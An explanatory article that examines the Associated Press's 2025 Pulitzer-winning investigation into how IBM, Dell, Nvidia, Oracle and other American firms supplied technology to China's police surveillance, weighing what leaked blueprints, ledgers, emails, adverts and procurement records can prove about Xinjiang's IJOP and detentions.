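# The AP investigation by Dake Kang and colleagues into US technology in China's police surveillance

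## The AP series and the documents behind it

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, published an investigation into the technology that China's police use to watch the population. The AP concluded that over the past quarter century American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Dake Kang, who covers Chinese politics and technology for the agency from Beijing, led the reporting. The main story, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), published on 9 September, put the companies' sales to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms at billions of dollars. IBM and the other companies that replied said they had complied with all laws, sanctions and export controls.

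A companion piece, the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, grouped the examples by type of technology. The Associated Press' *US government allowed and even helped US firms sell tech* (2025), published on 29 October, covered the US government's role in the trade. Fortune ran it under the names of Garance Burke, Kang and Byron Tau. On 12 December, Kang (2025) reported on Li Chuanliang, a retired official whom the Chinese government pursued abroad using surveillance technology.

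The series won the Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting on 4 May 2026. The Pulitzer Prizes (2026) named Kang, Burke, Tau and their AP colleague Aniruddha Ghosal, with the independent reporter Yael Grauer as contributor. The award covers the whole project, which also includes reports on Nepal and the US Border Patrol, rather than the findings about China alone.

### The Golden Shield and predictive policing

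The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police. The Golden Shield is the ministry's national programme to digitise police records, connect the databases that hold them, and add tools for monitoring people and censoring the internet. Kang dates the planning to soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Radio Free Asia's *US tech products enable Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang, researchers find* dates the launch to 1998.

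Three engineers who worked for the government of Xinjiang, the far western region where the Uyghur minority lives, told Kang that in 2009 the police there already used American products but their databases were not linked. After deadly riots that July, officials set out to merge police files with data from banks, railways and phone companies.

The scope of the Golden Shield depends partly on how it is defined. Weber and Ververis (2021), in *China's Surveillance State*, argue that a storage server or a location tool plays as much of a role in it as a camera with facial recognition. By that definition, a company that sold the police an ordinary server helped to build the system. A narrower definition would include only companies that worked on the design or at least adapted their products for police use. The AP reports both kinds of conduct, and the phrase "designed and built" covers both.

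Predictive policing means combining data about people to flag those police think are likely to commit crimes or protest, and acting before they do. The systems Kang describes draw on texts, calls, payments, flights, video, DNA swabs, mail deliveries, and water and power use. In The Intercept's *How Oracle Sells Repression in China* (2021), Edward Schwarck, an Oxford doctoral student who has written about how the practice began in China, explained the official reasoning that reacting to events is no longer enough "because by then it's too late".

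The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021) describes a case from Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital. An automated police system ordered an investigation of "Travelers", a group on the messaging app WeChat in which someone had offered free trips to another province. According to the order, the group had over 200 minority members, many of them relatives of people in custody. Police rounded up one man who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. The officers wrote that they did not suspect him of anything, but they confiscated his phone and had the neighbourhood monitor his household, apparently because his eldest sister had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group five months earlier.

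"Key persons" are people on police blacklists, whose movements the police track and often restrict. The label is also used outside Xinjiang and for people the state does not accuse of terrorism. Kang's main story follows the Yangs, a farming family in the eastern province of Jiangsu. Officials treat them as troublemakers because they keep petitioning over the seizure of their one and a half acres. The government receives their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls. They have tried to reach Beijing 20 times in the past few years, and masked men have seized them, often before they set out. In April 2025 the authorities sent the father criminal charges, which listed the cost of stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning" as about $37,000.

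### Where the evidence came from

The team worked for three years. Kang (2025), in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, described what it gathered.

| Material | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Classified government documents, blueprints and accounting ledgers | Thousands of pages | A Chinese military contractor that worked with IBM. A whistleblower took them out of China and an intermediary gave them to the AP |
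| Internal emails and a database from Landasoft | Over 20,000 emails; one "large" database | Grauer obtained them from an intermediary |
| Marketing presentations, flyers, pamphlets and posts | Hundreds | Often the companies themselves; also police trade fairs, websites and WeChat accounts |
| Procurement records | Over 4,000, plus others that AP reporters found | Mainly ChinaFile, a magazine of the non-profit Asia Society |
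| Research papers, news articles, corporate reports, court judgments | No figure given | Public sources, mostly inside China |
| Interviews | More than 100 people | Engineers, executives, officials, police officers and experts, in a dozen territories |

The military contractor is Huadi, a state-owned company that, according to the AP, worked with IBM on the Golden Shield. Landasoft, based in Shanghai, once resold IBM's i2, a program police analysts use to map links between people, and later sold similar software of its own to police in Xinjiang. The investigation began with the Landasoft leak, which the reporters followed to IBM, back to the 2000s and eventually to the Huadi papers. For the December story, Kang also had thousands of pages of legal, property and corporate records and interrogation transcripts, as well as interviews with nine lawyers.

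The AP's main story refers to "tens of thousands of pages" of confidential corporate and government documents, but the otherwise identical sentence in the detailed findings has "thousands". The difference does not affect the findings, but the smaller figure is safer to repeat because the article on methods also gives thousands of pages for the classified material.

The AP checked the two leaks differently. For the Landasoft material, reporters searched phone numbers and compared the contents with public information. Chinese corporate records independently confirmed that the company had been a reseller of i2. A forger would have had trouble matching facts outside the leak thousands of times over. For the classified papers, the AP relied on three outside experts on Chinese surveillance, who all judged them authentic. It named one, Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM, who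 called it "effectively inconceivable" that the papers were not legitimate and found them consistent with hundreds of others he had reviewed. This is strong testimony that the papers are genuine, but weaker testimony that everything in them is accurate, which Healy did not address.

Readers can check little of this themselves. The whistleblower and both intermediaries are anonymous, as are most of the people from China who spoke to the AP. Their reasons for anonymity are credible, since police tracked down AP reporters during the investigation and took them in for questioning. Some witnesses are named, including Nureli Abliz, one of the three Xinjiang engineers, who now lives in Germany. The AP used government contracts to check the engineers' claims that police systems ran on American products.

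Kang's article on methods gives an address for tips but no archive of the blueprints or emails. The copies of the September stories in Fortune, The Independent and the Denver Gazette carry no correction notice, though these copies might not reflect a notice or an archive on the AP's own site. For now, an outsider who doubts a particular reading of a Huadi page has to rely on the AP's translation and selection. But companies and government offices published many of the marketing posts and procurement records, so a reader of Chinese can look for the originals.

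### What each kind of document can prove

The Huadi blueprints are the main evidence for the word "designed" in the AP's central finding, because they concern the architecture of the police system and, by Kang's account, show IBM working on it in 2009. Blueprints are evidence of what their drafters planned to build and with whom, but even genuine ones cannot prove on their own that the police built each part as drawn.

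A ledger is better evidence of payment. According to Kang, the whistleblower's ledger shows that police spent tens of millions of dollars on upgrades to Golden Shield systems, buying products made by Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and IBM, among others. But police often buy through a reseller, a separate company that sells a manufacturer's goods to the final customer, so an entry for an Oracle database does not establish whether Oracle dealt with the police or knew where the database was going.

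The procurement records are also of two kinds, with the same gap between them. A tender is a public notice that a police bureau wants to buy something, and the bureau may never buy it. An award notice names the winner of a contract and is much closer to proof of a sale. Kang writes that many of the records showed purchases. Some are contracts, often with third parties, to maintain older IBM, Dell, HP or Cisco equipment. These are good evidence that police still have the equipment, but almost no evidence of what its manufacturer is doing today.

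Advertisements are evidence of what the companies knew and intended, which is mostly what their defenses have been about. A firm's claim that it could not have known how police would use its products is hard to defend if its own brochure offers to help them control "key persons". Kang found that phrase and other Communist Party terms, such as "stability maintenance", in sales pitches from American companies. But sellers exaggerate, and an advertisement is poor evidence that anyone bought the product.

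In 2021, Oracle and The Intercept disagreed over whether Oracle's slides about Chinese police described real uses of its software. At a conference in California in 2018, an Oracle engineer had presented a "case outline" in which police in Liaoning province used four Oracle products for "criminal analysis and prediction". Oracle's spokesperson, Jessica Moore, called the presentation "theoretical" and the company's police marketing in general "aspirational". Xavier Lopez, a former senior director at Oracle, had co-presented a similar case the year before. He said that case was not hypothetical, because a provincial police force had licensed the software and supplied the account of its use. Moore replied that Oracle knew of no such implementation. The slides alone don't settle the question. Lopez's testimony makes the sale more likely than not, though a contract would be stronger evidence than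 either statement.

Emails are useful evidence because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. When a Landasoft project manager tells a colleague that the firm's platform "is developed based on i2", there is little reason to suspect a sales pitch. But the email shows only that the manager believed this. Establishing whether Landasoft copied code, or only the program's features and look, would require comparing the two pieces of software.

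Interviews have a similar limit. Officials in Ürümqi put Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher, in charge of collecting information on her neighbours. She remembers seeing the logos of Oracle, Microsoft and Intel on screens in a district office. Her account is good evidence that the companies' products were there, but she could not be expected to know who had sold them.

### What was already known

The involvement of American companies was already public before 2025. Axios' *How U.S. tech powers China's surveillance state* (2018) reported that their technology had long powered parts of the system. In 2021, Weber and Ververis named Cisco, Dell, HP, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle as companies that still supplied vital equipment to Chinese police departments. Both were doctoral candidates at the time, and the South China Morning Post's *UK-published technology report* noted that their grant came from Top10VPN,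 a website that covers censorship circumvention tools and digital rights. Weber, now at the German Council on Foreign Relations, is also one of the experts quoted in the AP's main story, where he says that "everything was built on American tech". His view supports the AP's conclusion, but it isn't a fresh assessment because he had already published on the subject in 2021.

Two investigations in The Intercept came closer to the AP's subject. In January 2021 Grauer reported on a 52-gigabyte police database from Ürümqi, with close to 250 million rows, which police had compiled with a Landasoft reporting tool. The Xinjiang Documentation Project has since published translations of internal reports from that leak, and Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) used a police master list in the database to identify files on residents' phones. Over 1,000 different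 files, from about 1,400 phones, matched the list, and 57 per cent of them appeared to be common Islamic religious material. The AP describes its own leaks as previously unreported and does not explain how its Landasoft database relates to the earlier one, so these outside analyses support Grauer's sourcing in general but do not confirm the newer material.

The second investigation, by Mara Hvistendahl in February 2021, was about Oracle. It drew on dozens of company documents from 2010 to 2020, most of them marketing materials. A follow-up that April, The Intercept's *How a Chinese Surveillance Broker Became Oracle's Partner of the Year*, covered Digital China, a broker whose subsidiaries offered services to Chinese police and defence bodies. Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck responded publicly in *The Intercept's "Reporting" on Oracle is Little More than Association by Innuendo*.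 He called the February story "deeply at odds with reality" and complained that the story's experts had no first-hand knowledge of Oracle's business.

That complaint is harder to make against the AP's new material, much of which comes from inside the Chinese firms that did the work. Hvistendahl had presentations in which Oracle described what police could do with its products. Kang and Grauer had a contractor's plans and accounts for the police system itself, and correspondence in which staff at a former IBM reseller discussed how they had made their own version of IBM's software.

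## IBM, the Golden Shield and the software used in Xinjiang

The AP's case against IBM has two parts, each based on a different leak. The Huadi papers concern the design of the Golden Shield. The Landasoft emails concern i2, software that Chinese resellers sold to police. Landasoft's own staff said the company later copied i2 for use in Xinjiang.

### Design work with Huadi

Huadi is a subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor. According to Kang, the classified blueprints show that it worked with IBM in 2009 on the second phase of the Golden Shield, which was meant to build up predictive policing. One blueprint contains the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule" and lays out databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online.

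The AP reports that Huadi and IBM also designed national intelligence systems, including a counterterrorism system. The Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's secret police, used these systems. The two companies also worked on the national fingerprint database. In 2009, IBM was one of three American companies that sold software for the police's mapping system, for hundreds of thousands of dollars in all. Such systems now alert officers when a blacklisted person leaves a province, a county or even a village.

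This makes a working partnership on police systems very likely, but it is harder to tell how much of the design was IBM's own. Kang's articles nearly always describe Huadi as working "with" IBM, and they don't specify which parts IBM's engineers designed, what the company earned, or whether it saw the political goals in Huadi's papers. "Design" could mean laying out the architecture of the whole system or advising a contractor on which databases would run well together, and a blueprint might present either as joint work.

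The AP also says American companies brought predictive policing to China. A former Xinjiang police official, who gave only the surname Wang, told Kang that "these concepts all came from the West". Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) also traces the approach to the West, but to Britain rather than the United States. It says the Ministry of Public Security changed its approach in 2003, when it began to adopt "Intelligence-Led Policing", a model that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. So Chinese police had already chosen the general approach by the time of the Huadi blueprints, though American companies may still have supplied most of the tools.

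IBM did not deny working with Huadi. It called any relationship it may have had with Chinese government agencies "old, stale interactions". It added that if anyone is abusing older systems today, the misuse is outside its control and "was not contemplated by IBM decades ago". This reply does not fit the dates well, since the blueprints were 16 years old when the AP published its findings, and IBM told the AP that it suspended business relations with Huadi only in 2019. "Misuse" is also a doubtful word. If the planners of a police database meant it to strengthen party rule, police who use it against the party's critics are using it as intended. IBM would have a better defence if it did not know of that purpose, but the passages the AP has quoted don't settle whether it did.

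IBM gave a more specific answer about the fingerprint database, and the AP printed two versions of it. In the main story, IBM denies ever selling the Chinese government a "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" that was "in violation of US law". The detailed findings omit the words about US law and add that any misuse for fingerprinting happened without IBM's knowledge or assistance. The denial is much narrower with the legal qualifier. Neither version rules out that IBM sold general-purpose products and Huadi then built the database on them.

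### Tens of millions or billions

The Huadi ledger records tens of millions of dollars that police spent on products from IBM, Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft and others. The AP's headline figure of "billions" is larger because it covers a quarter of a century, many more sellers, and buyers other than the police.

But the AP's September articles offer little support for the larger sum. They contain no calculation, no breakdown by seller or buyer, and no outside estimate. The 4,000 or more procurement records might add up to a large total, but the AP does not report adding them up. Much of the money could also have come from Chinese camera makers buying chips and hard drives, rather than from police. The documented figure for police spending on the Golden Shield itself is "tens of millions", which the AP does not divide among the companies.

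### From i2 to Landasoft's own platform

In August 2009, a month after the riots in Xinjiang, IBM produced a pamphlet for Chinese officials that cited the violence and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability" and "prevent problems before they happen". Xinjiang's government was looking for similar technology at the time. The engineers Kang interviewed recalled officials demanding complete information on every suspicious person and on their relatives going back three generations. IBM executives travelled around China courting officials, and in December the company opened an "IBM Institute for Electronic Governance Innovation" in Beijing.

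The pamphlet counts against IBM's statement that it never contemplated misuse, because the company was marketing preventive policing with unrest in Xinjiang as its example. It is not evidence that IBM foresaw the mass detention that came seven years later, and the AP does not trace any contract to the pamphlet.

IBM bought i2 in 2011, promoted the software's ability to analyse Chinese social media, and licensed Landasoft to sell it to China's police. Kang traced IBM's partnership with Landasoft and its affiliates back to the 2000s. According to the leaked emails, IBM's agents in China sold i2 throughout the 2010s to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security and other police units.

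IBM replied that it has no record of any i2 sale to the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation* (2025) adds that IBM was not aware of any interaction between Landasoft and that bureau. Both statements could be true even if the emails are accurate, because a manufacturer's records may list the reseller but not the final customer. Still, IBM had licensed Landasoft to sell to police, so it had good reason to expect that police were buying the software.

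The reply also covers only one region's police, not the Ministry of State Security or police elsewhere in China. An undated IBM marketing presentation, which metadata suggests is from 2018, listed the internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou as users of i2. IBM held a conference in Beijing to promote the software in 2018.

IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. The AP gives no dates for individual sales in Xinjiang, so its articles do not establish whether any agent sold i2 there after the ban. The articles also do not make clear whether the ban applied to resellers.

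In 2014, bombs went off at a train station in Xinjiang's capital hours after a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, who demanded a crackdown. At a closed-door exposition in the region in April 2015, Landasoft advertised its own software, which was similar to i2 and which it said could be used to detain extremists before they caused trouble. Nureli Abliz, then an engineer for the Xinjiang government, saw the company's booth. "I thought then that this was the end of humanity," he told Kang. Landasoft signed contracts with Xinjiang police that autumn, and the crackdown began in late 2016.

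The project manager's email said that the platform "is developed based on i2". Kang also reports that staff described the software as copied from i2 and customised for the Chinese market, and that it used a proprietary data visualisation system developed by i2. If it did use that system, it contained some of IBM's code, with or without a licence. The AP had a leaked copy of Landasoft's software but does not report comparing its code with i2's.

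IBM's responsibility is much greater for the resale than for the copy. IBM chose and licensed its agents, and it could have asked where the software was going. If IBM really ended its partnership with Landasoft in 2014, it did so before Abliz saw the new platform. Nothing in the AP's reporting suggests that IBM approved the copy or made money from it. The emails therefore support the claim that a former IBM reseller based its police software on i2, but not the stronger claim that IBM supplied the software behind the mass detentions.

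### Landasoft, CETC and the IJOP

Kang writes that Landasoft's software "powered" the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that flagged people in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's earlier *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018) cites procurement notices dating from August 2016 that identify a different supplier, a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. CETC had announced in March 2016 that it had won a government contract for a program to collate people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism.

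The following year Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officers used to communicate with the IJOP. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app for the organisation and found that another CETC company had developed it. The AP's September articles do not mention CETC.

The two attributions can both be right. Human Rights Watch studied the app and the procurement notices but called the central system "largely a black box", so other companies' software could have been running inside or beside it. There is good evidence that Landasoft was working for the same police. The Xinjiang Documentation Project describes a Landasoft-built "Report App" through which the Ürümqi police received more than 400,000 internal reports between April 2017 and April 2019. The Intercept's 2021 account of the Ürümqi police database distinguishes Landasoft's product, branded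 iTap, from the IJOP, a government system that sends orders to the police. Police phones carried one app for filing tips and another for the IJOP.

Kalbinur Sidik's testimony links Landasoft's software more directly to decisions about whom to detain. In May 2017 she visited a district office in Ürümqi where a computer was running a Landasoft program, according to Kang, with a button marked "Push Alert". When an official clicked it, names filled the screen, and the official explained that police would detain and interrogate these people.

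Most likely, CETC's companies supplied the platform and the officers' app, while Landasoft supplied software that compiled and analysed files on individuals, at least in Ürümqi. Landasoft's autumn 2015 contracts came before CETC's announcement, so its work may have begun as a separate project that police later connected to the IJOP. No published contract confirms this. But several companies built the system, so saying that one supplier's software "powered" it probably overstates that supplier's role.

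### From data to detention

The process began with data collection on a very large scale. Human Rights Watch lists sources including cameras, checkpoints, devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers, and records of people's health, banking, vehicles and family planning. Officials also visited homes. A businessman in Ürümqi had to state on a form for the IJOP how many times a day he prayed and which mosque he attended. The officers' app had fields for a person's blood type and exact height. The Intercept found that the authorities collected close to 11 million text messages in Ürümqi alone over 23 months.

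The system tied this information to each person's national identity number. Landasoft's software then compiled a dossier and attached tags, such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Sidik saw "Goes out at night", "Overseas phone" and "unemployed" on the screen in the district office.

Much of the flagging seems to have followed simple rules. According to Human Rights Watch, driving a car registered to someone else was enough to prompt an investigation. Using more electricity than normal was another trigger. A team of officials posted to a village reported that the IJOP had flagged people who stopped paying their phone bills without a reason. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, although it could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the Ürümqi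 files for The Intercept, thought the police's use of machine learning was growing, mainly for facial recognition.

Administrators questioned the people the software had tagged and calculated a risk score for each. According to Kang, scores often started at 100, with points deducted for reasons such as growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. Leaked messages show that hundreds of thousands of people were tagged "untrustworthy".

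The IJOP then sent names to local police and officials in what the police files call "pushes". The order to investigate the "Travelers" group on WeChat was one of these, and a single precinct in Ürümqi received 40 pushes in 2018. Officials were supposed to act the same day. They visited the person, asked questions, searched the phone and reported back through the app.

Kang writes that the IJOP had the authority to trigger arrests, but also that administrators decided whom to detain. The documents support the second description. Officials checked each name and weighed the data against other information, including how the person behaved at political "study meetings". In practice, officials had little room to be lenient. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators told the AP that their superiors set arrest quotas. Sidik saw attendance at her compound's compulsory flag-raising ceremony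 fall from 400 people to just over 100.

### One week in June 2017

The AP reports that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week of 2017 and that police detained most of them. The figure matches a confidential bulletin of 25 June 2017, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017). The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published it in the China Cables, a leak of Communist Party documents about Xinjiang's camps, as ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* explains. The bulletin breaks down what happened to the people flagged between 19 and 25 June:

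| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official term for the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

About two thirds were detained or interned within days, so the AP's "most" is correct. The Irish Times' *China Cables* makes the stronger claim that officials deemed almost everyone the system identified worthy of detention or internment. That is also a fair reading if the 5,508 are included, since the wording suggests that officials would have detained them if they could. The English translation contains errors, such as prefecture figures that add up to 200 more than the stated total.

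The AP leaves out that the 24,412 people came from only four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, with two thirds from Kashgar, so the number for the whole region may have been higher. The bulletin is evidence about the IJOP, not about any supplier, and doesn't mention Landasoft or CETC.

### Errors in the system

The officials who wrote the bulletin knew the data was poor. The people flagged included some who had moved away, some whose phones were registered under other names, and some who had died and whose identity documents were being used by others. The Party command treated these failures as grounds for more suspicion. It told local officials that people who were difficult to check were "risks within risks", and ordered searches both where they had come from and where they had gone.

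Landasoft's emails describe engineers rushing to fix a software bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the program had wrongly rated as high-risk. A former police officer told the AP that he checked people's identity cards and found that surveillance cameras had often misidentified them. Police investigations sometimes cleared people. Police in Ürümqi investigated one young woman because a school friend had gone to study at Stanford University, then recorded that she was free of suspicion.

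Abliz said that superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie" and that the IJOP's list of people was "absolutely correct". The system flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss at first thought it was a mistake, but when he found her name in the IJOP, he told her she would end up in the camps. An officer gave her a confession to sign and would not tell her what she had done.

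People who worked for the system were also arrested. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant whose job included questioning residents at their doors, described the arrest of a young police officer in his village in 2018. The officer had sent many people to the camps before his own name came up. Liu went along with the arrest because he was afraid to refuse.

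## Dell, Nvidia, Intel, Oracle and the other suppliers

IBM is the only American company that the AP describes as a partner in designing the police system. The AP's case against the other suppliers is mostly about sales and advertising, so its strength depends largely on whether each company dealt directly with the police.

For *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, a 2022 study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver examined thousands of Chinese procurement records. According to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*, Haver found that police bodies bought American products legally at industry exhibitions, through agents and distributors, and from American companies' own subsidiaries in China. The AP often says a product was "sold" without saying which of these routes it took.

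### Dell and VMware

In 2019 Dell announced on its official WeChat account that it had teamed up with Yitu, a Chinese surveillance firm, to sell an AI-powered laptop to Chinese police. In the post, Dell called the laptop "military-grade" and advertised "all-race recognition".

Dell published the post itself, so there is little doubt that the two companies promoted the laptop together and had police in mind as customers. It is unclear whether any police force bought one, because the Associated Press cites no contract or sales figure. It also cites no test of the recognition feature and doesn't say whose software did the recognising, though Yitu is the likelier source because facial recognition is its business.

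The phrase "all-race recognition" could mean that the laptop sorted people by race, or that it recognised faces equally well whatever their race. The AP lists the post under "ethnic repression", which suggests the first reading, but its articles give only the English phrase, not the Chinese original. Other Chinese police suppliers were more explicit. Radio Free Asia described a system from Xiamen Dragon Information Technology that let police tag people as Uyghur, Tibetan or Han Chinese. The company listed Dell, Microsoft, Oracle, HP, IBM and Cisco as partners, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Tibet's police to build a big data product.

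Dell told the AP that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to ensure compliance with US export controls, but this does not explain the race feature. Dell would also find it hard to claim it did not know about conditions in Xinjiang, because it hosted an industry summit in the region's capital in 2019, when the mass detentions were well under way.

An earlier post is better evidence of actual work for the police. In 2016 Dell wrote on WeChat that its services had assisted China's internet police in "cracking down on rumormongers". Dell may have exaggerated, but it was describing past help and presenting censorship as a success.

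The AP's third finding is that Dell and its "then-subsidiary" VMware sold cloud software and storage devices to police, and to bodies that supply data to police, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. The term "then-subsidiary" is wrong for 2022, because Dell acquired VMware in 2016 and spun it off in November 2021. Dell's business is storage devices and VMware's is cloud software, so any storage sale in 2022 was probably made by Dell and any software sale by VMware, which Dell no longer owned. The AP does not say which kind of sale it found for 2022, or how many of the buyers were police.

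Dell's responsibility is clearer for the years when it owned VMware. During the crackdown VMware, then owned by Dell, advertised its cooperation with the Xinjiang authorities on its website. In the same period Landasoft, the former IBM reseller, bought software from Pivotal, a cloud company that Dell also controlled. But VMware's statement that internet police in cities across China used its software was made in 2014, before Dell bought it. Broadcom, which acquired VMware in 2023, did not comment on the record.

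### Nvidia and Intel

Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI features to camera systems, including systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. According to Kang, these partnerships lasted until the US imposed sanctions. The AP's September articles don't name the three companies or give the date each partnership ended. If the companies are Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, usually ranked as the largest, the partnerships would have ended years apart, because the US blacklisted Hikvision and Dahua in October 2019 but Uniview only in December 2024.

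In 2022 Nvidia posted on WeChat that two smaller Chinese surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train AI patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. In an older post, from 2013 or later, Nvidia said a Chinese police institute used its chips for research on surveillance technology.

Nvidia replied that it makes no surveillance systems or software, has no dealings with Chinese police, and no longer works with Watrix or GEOAI. These statements are all in the present tense, and Nvidia did not address its past work with police. The first claim is fair in a limited sense, since a chip maker supplies computing power and another company usually writes the facial recognition software. But Nvidia advertised these uses, so it knew about them.

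Intel's best-documented case is its work with Hisign, a Chinese fingerprinting company. Intel said in marketing material from 2019 that the two had partnered to make Hisign's fingerprint readers more effective, and that a municipal police bureau had helped to test the new reader "in an actual application scenario". The police bureau's role in the test makes this stronger evidence than the Dell laptop post. Hisign also sold to police in Xinjiang, but the AP does not report that the readers it developed with Intel went there.

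Chinese media still described Hisign as an Intel partner in 2024. Intel told the AP that it has had no technical engagement with Hisign since that year and would "act swiftly" if it learned of any "credible misuse". This is consistent with about five years of cooperation after the police test. Intel also implies that police use is acceptable unless someone reports abuse, although the product was meant to identify people for the police.

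### Oracle and Microsoft

Oracle and Microsoft supplied databases and servers, the less visible part of the system. Procurement records and a leaked database show that Chinese police systems, including those in Xinjiang, used their software. Police DNA laboratories bought Microsoft software to store genetic data. In Tibet, Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* describes a police database built on American technology, which the authorities use in a campaign against even moderate religious expression, language-rights advocacy and social work.

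Engineers in Xinjiang told Kang that officials favoured Chinese hardware but could not replace the foreign software, because it performed better and worked with systems that already ran on American products. This makes the databases more important than they might seem, since moving years of police records to a different one is slow and risky, even though a force can change its brand of camera fairly easily.

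Microsoft told the AP that it had reviewed the Golden Shield updates and found no sign that it "knowingly sold technology" to police or the military for them, but the AP lists it among the companies that sold "knowingly" to Chinese police or surveillance firms. The examples in the AP's September articles are much stronger evidence that the sales took place than that Microsoft made them knowingly. A police laboratory can buy database software from a distributor, and Landasoft opened its account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, through a self-service portal. Landasoft's emails show that it wanted to expand its cloud offerings to police clients, but Microsoft may not have known that. Microsoft says it retired the portal in 2021 and that any Landasoft data was deleted.

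Oracle did not comment on the record. Its position is weaker than Microsoft's because, as The Intercept reported in 2021, Oracle staff had presented police uses of the company's software at conferences.

### Thermo Fisher's DNA kits

Until the AP contacted it in August 2025, the Massachusetts biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific promoted DNA kits on its website as products for China's national DNA database. The company said it had "designed" them with the country's population in mind, and it named Uyghurs and Tibetans among the minorities this covered. The site featured the work of a Chinese police researcher who had spoken at a 2016 conference about using the company's kits to identify people as Uyghur or Manchu.

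Thermo Fisher replied that its kits work across diverse populations but "do not have the capability to distinguish among specific ethnic groups". This does not necessarily contradict the researcher. A forensic kit typically reads a set of markers that vary between people and produces a profile that police can match against a database. To guess someone's ethnicity, an analyst compares that profile with those of known groups in a separate step.

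A manufacturer also has a technical reason to mention minorities, since markers that tell individuals apart well in one population may do so less well in another. But this buyer was a police force collecting biometric data on a persecuted minority, and a kit that reliably identifies individual Uyghurs is useful to it whether or not the kit can detect ethnicity. The company ended sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but its website still named Uyghurs and Tibetans afterward.

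### The smaller cases

The AP's September articles give most of the remaining American companies a sentence or two each.

| Company | Product and date | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | "Digital fencing" sold to police, 2013; technology for comparing fingerprints, no date given | HP's own statement for the fencing | HP did not respond; Hewlett Packard Enterprise did not comment on the record |
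| Esri | Software for the police mapping system, 2009; its Beijing research centre marketed to police | Leaked blueprints for the 2009 sale | Denied involvement but did not reply to specific examples |
| Motorola | Encrypted radio for "sudden and mass events in Beijing"; walkie-talkies that officers still carried in 2025 | Leaked blueprints; patrols in Beijing | Did not respond |
| Seagate | Hard drives "tailor made" for AI video, to help police "control key persons", 2022; promoted to police again in 2025 | WeChat post; online posts | Follows all relevant laws |
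| Western Digital | Hard drives for AI video; partnership with Uniview, 2024 | Promotion at a police trade fair | Follows all relevant laws |
| Thermo Fisher | DNA kits, still promoted to police outside Xinjiang and Tibet in 2025 | Company website; police trade show | Follows export controls |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud account that Landasoft opened in 2018 | Leaked emails | Landasoft used "very limited cloud services for a brief period", and not for the Xinjiang software |

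The evidence of intent is clearest for Seagate. Hard drives are ordinary computer equipment, but Seagate advertised one using the police's own term for people on a blacklist. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Landasoft's account is evidence that it was a customer, but nothing the AP has published contradicts Amazon's statement that Landasoft made little use of its services.

Companies from other countries also sold or advertised to Chinese police. Sony said on WeChat that it had wired a Chinese prison with "intelligent" cameras. Toshiba wrote in 2022 that its drives could help police "identify and control suspicious" people. Samsung advertised memory cards for body cameras at police trade shows in 2023 and 2024. Hitachi advertised DNA sequencers to police in 2021, and police laboratories bought pipettes from the German firm Eppendorf in 2024. Eppendorf, Sony and Hitachi said they respected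 human rights but would not describe their business in China. Samsung and Toshiba did not respond, although a Toshiba sales director told the AP that the drives are "optimized and adapted for security systems".

The Chinese state-owned company Jinghua claimed on WeChat to have worked with Philips on a police body camera, and advertised Philips-branded cameras to police. Philips said that it had no partnership with Jinghua, had not authorised sales of such cameras in China, and would contact Jinghua about the posts. Dell, Nvidia and Seagate can't make the same defence, because they posted their advertisements on their own accounts.

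### The Yang family and equipment still in use in 2025

In April 2009 officials in Jiangsu ordered the Yangs and more than 300 other families off their land, which developers wanted for lakefront apartments and villas. The family sued the local police, and in June 2015 a judge ruled the seizure illegal. Weeks later police across China rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers, and officials told the Yangs that the ruling had been overturned.

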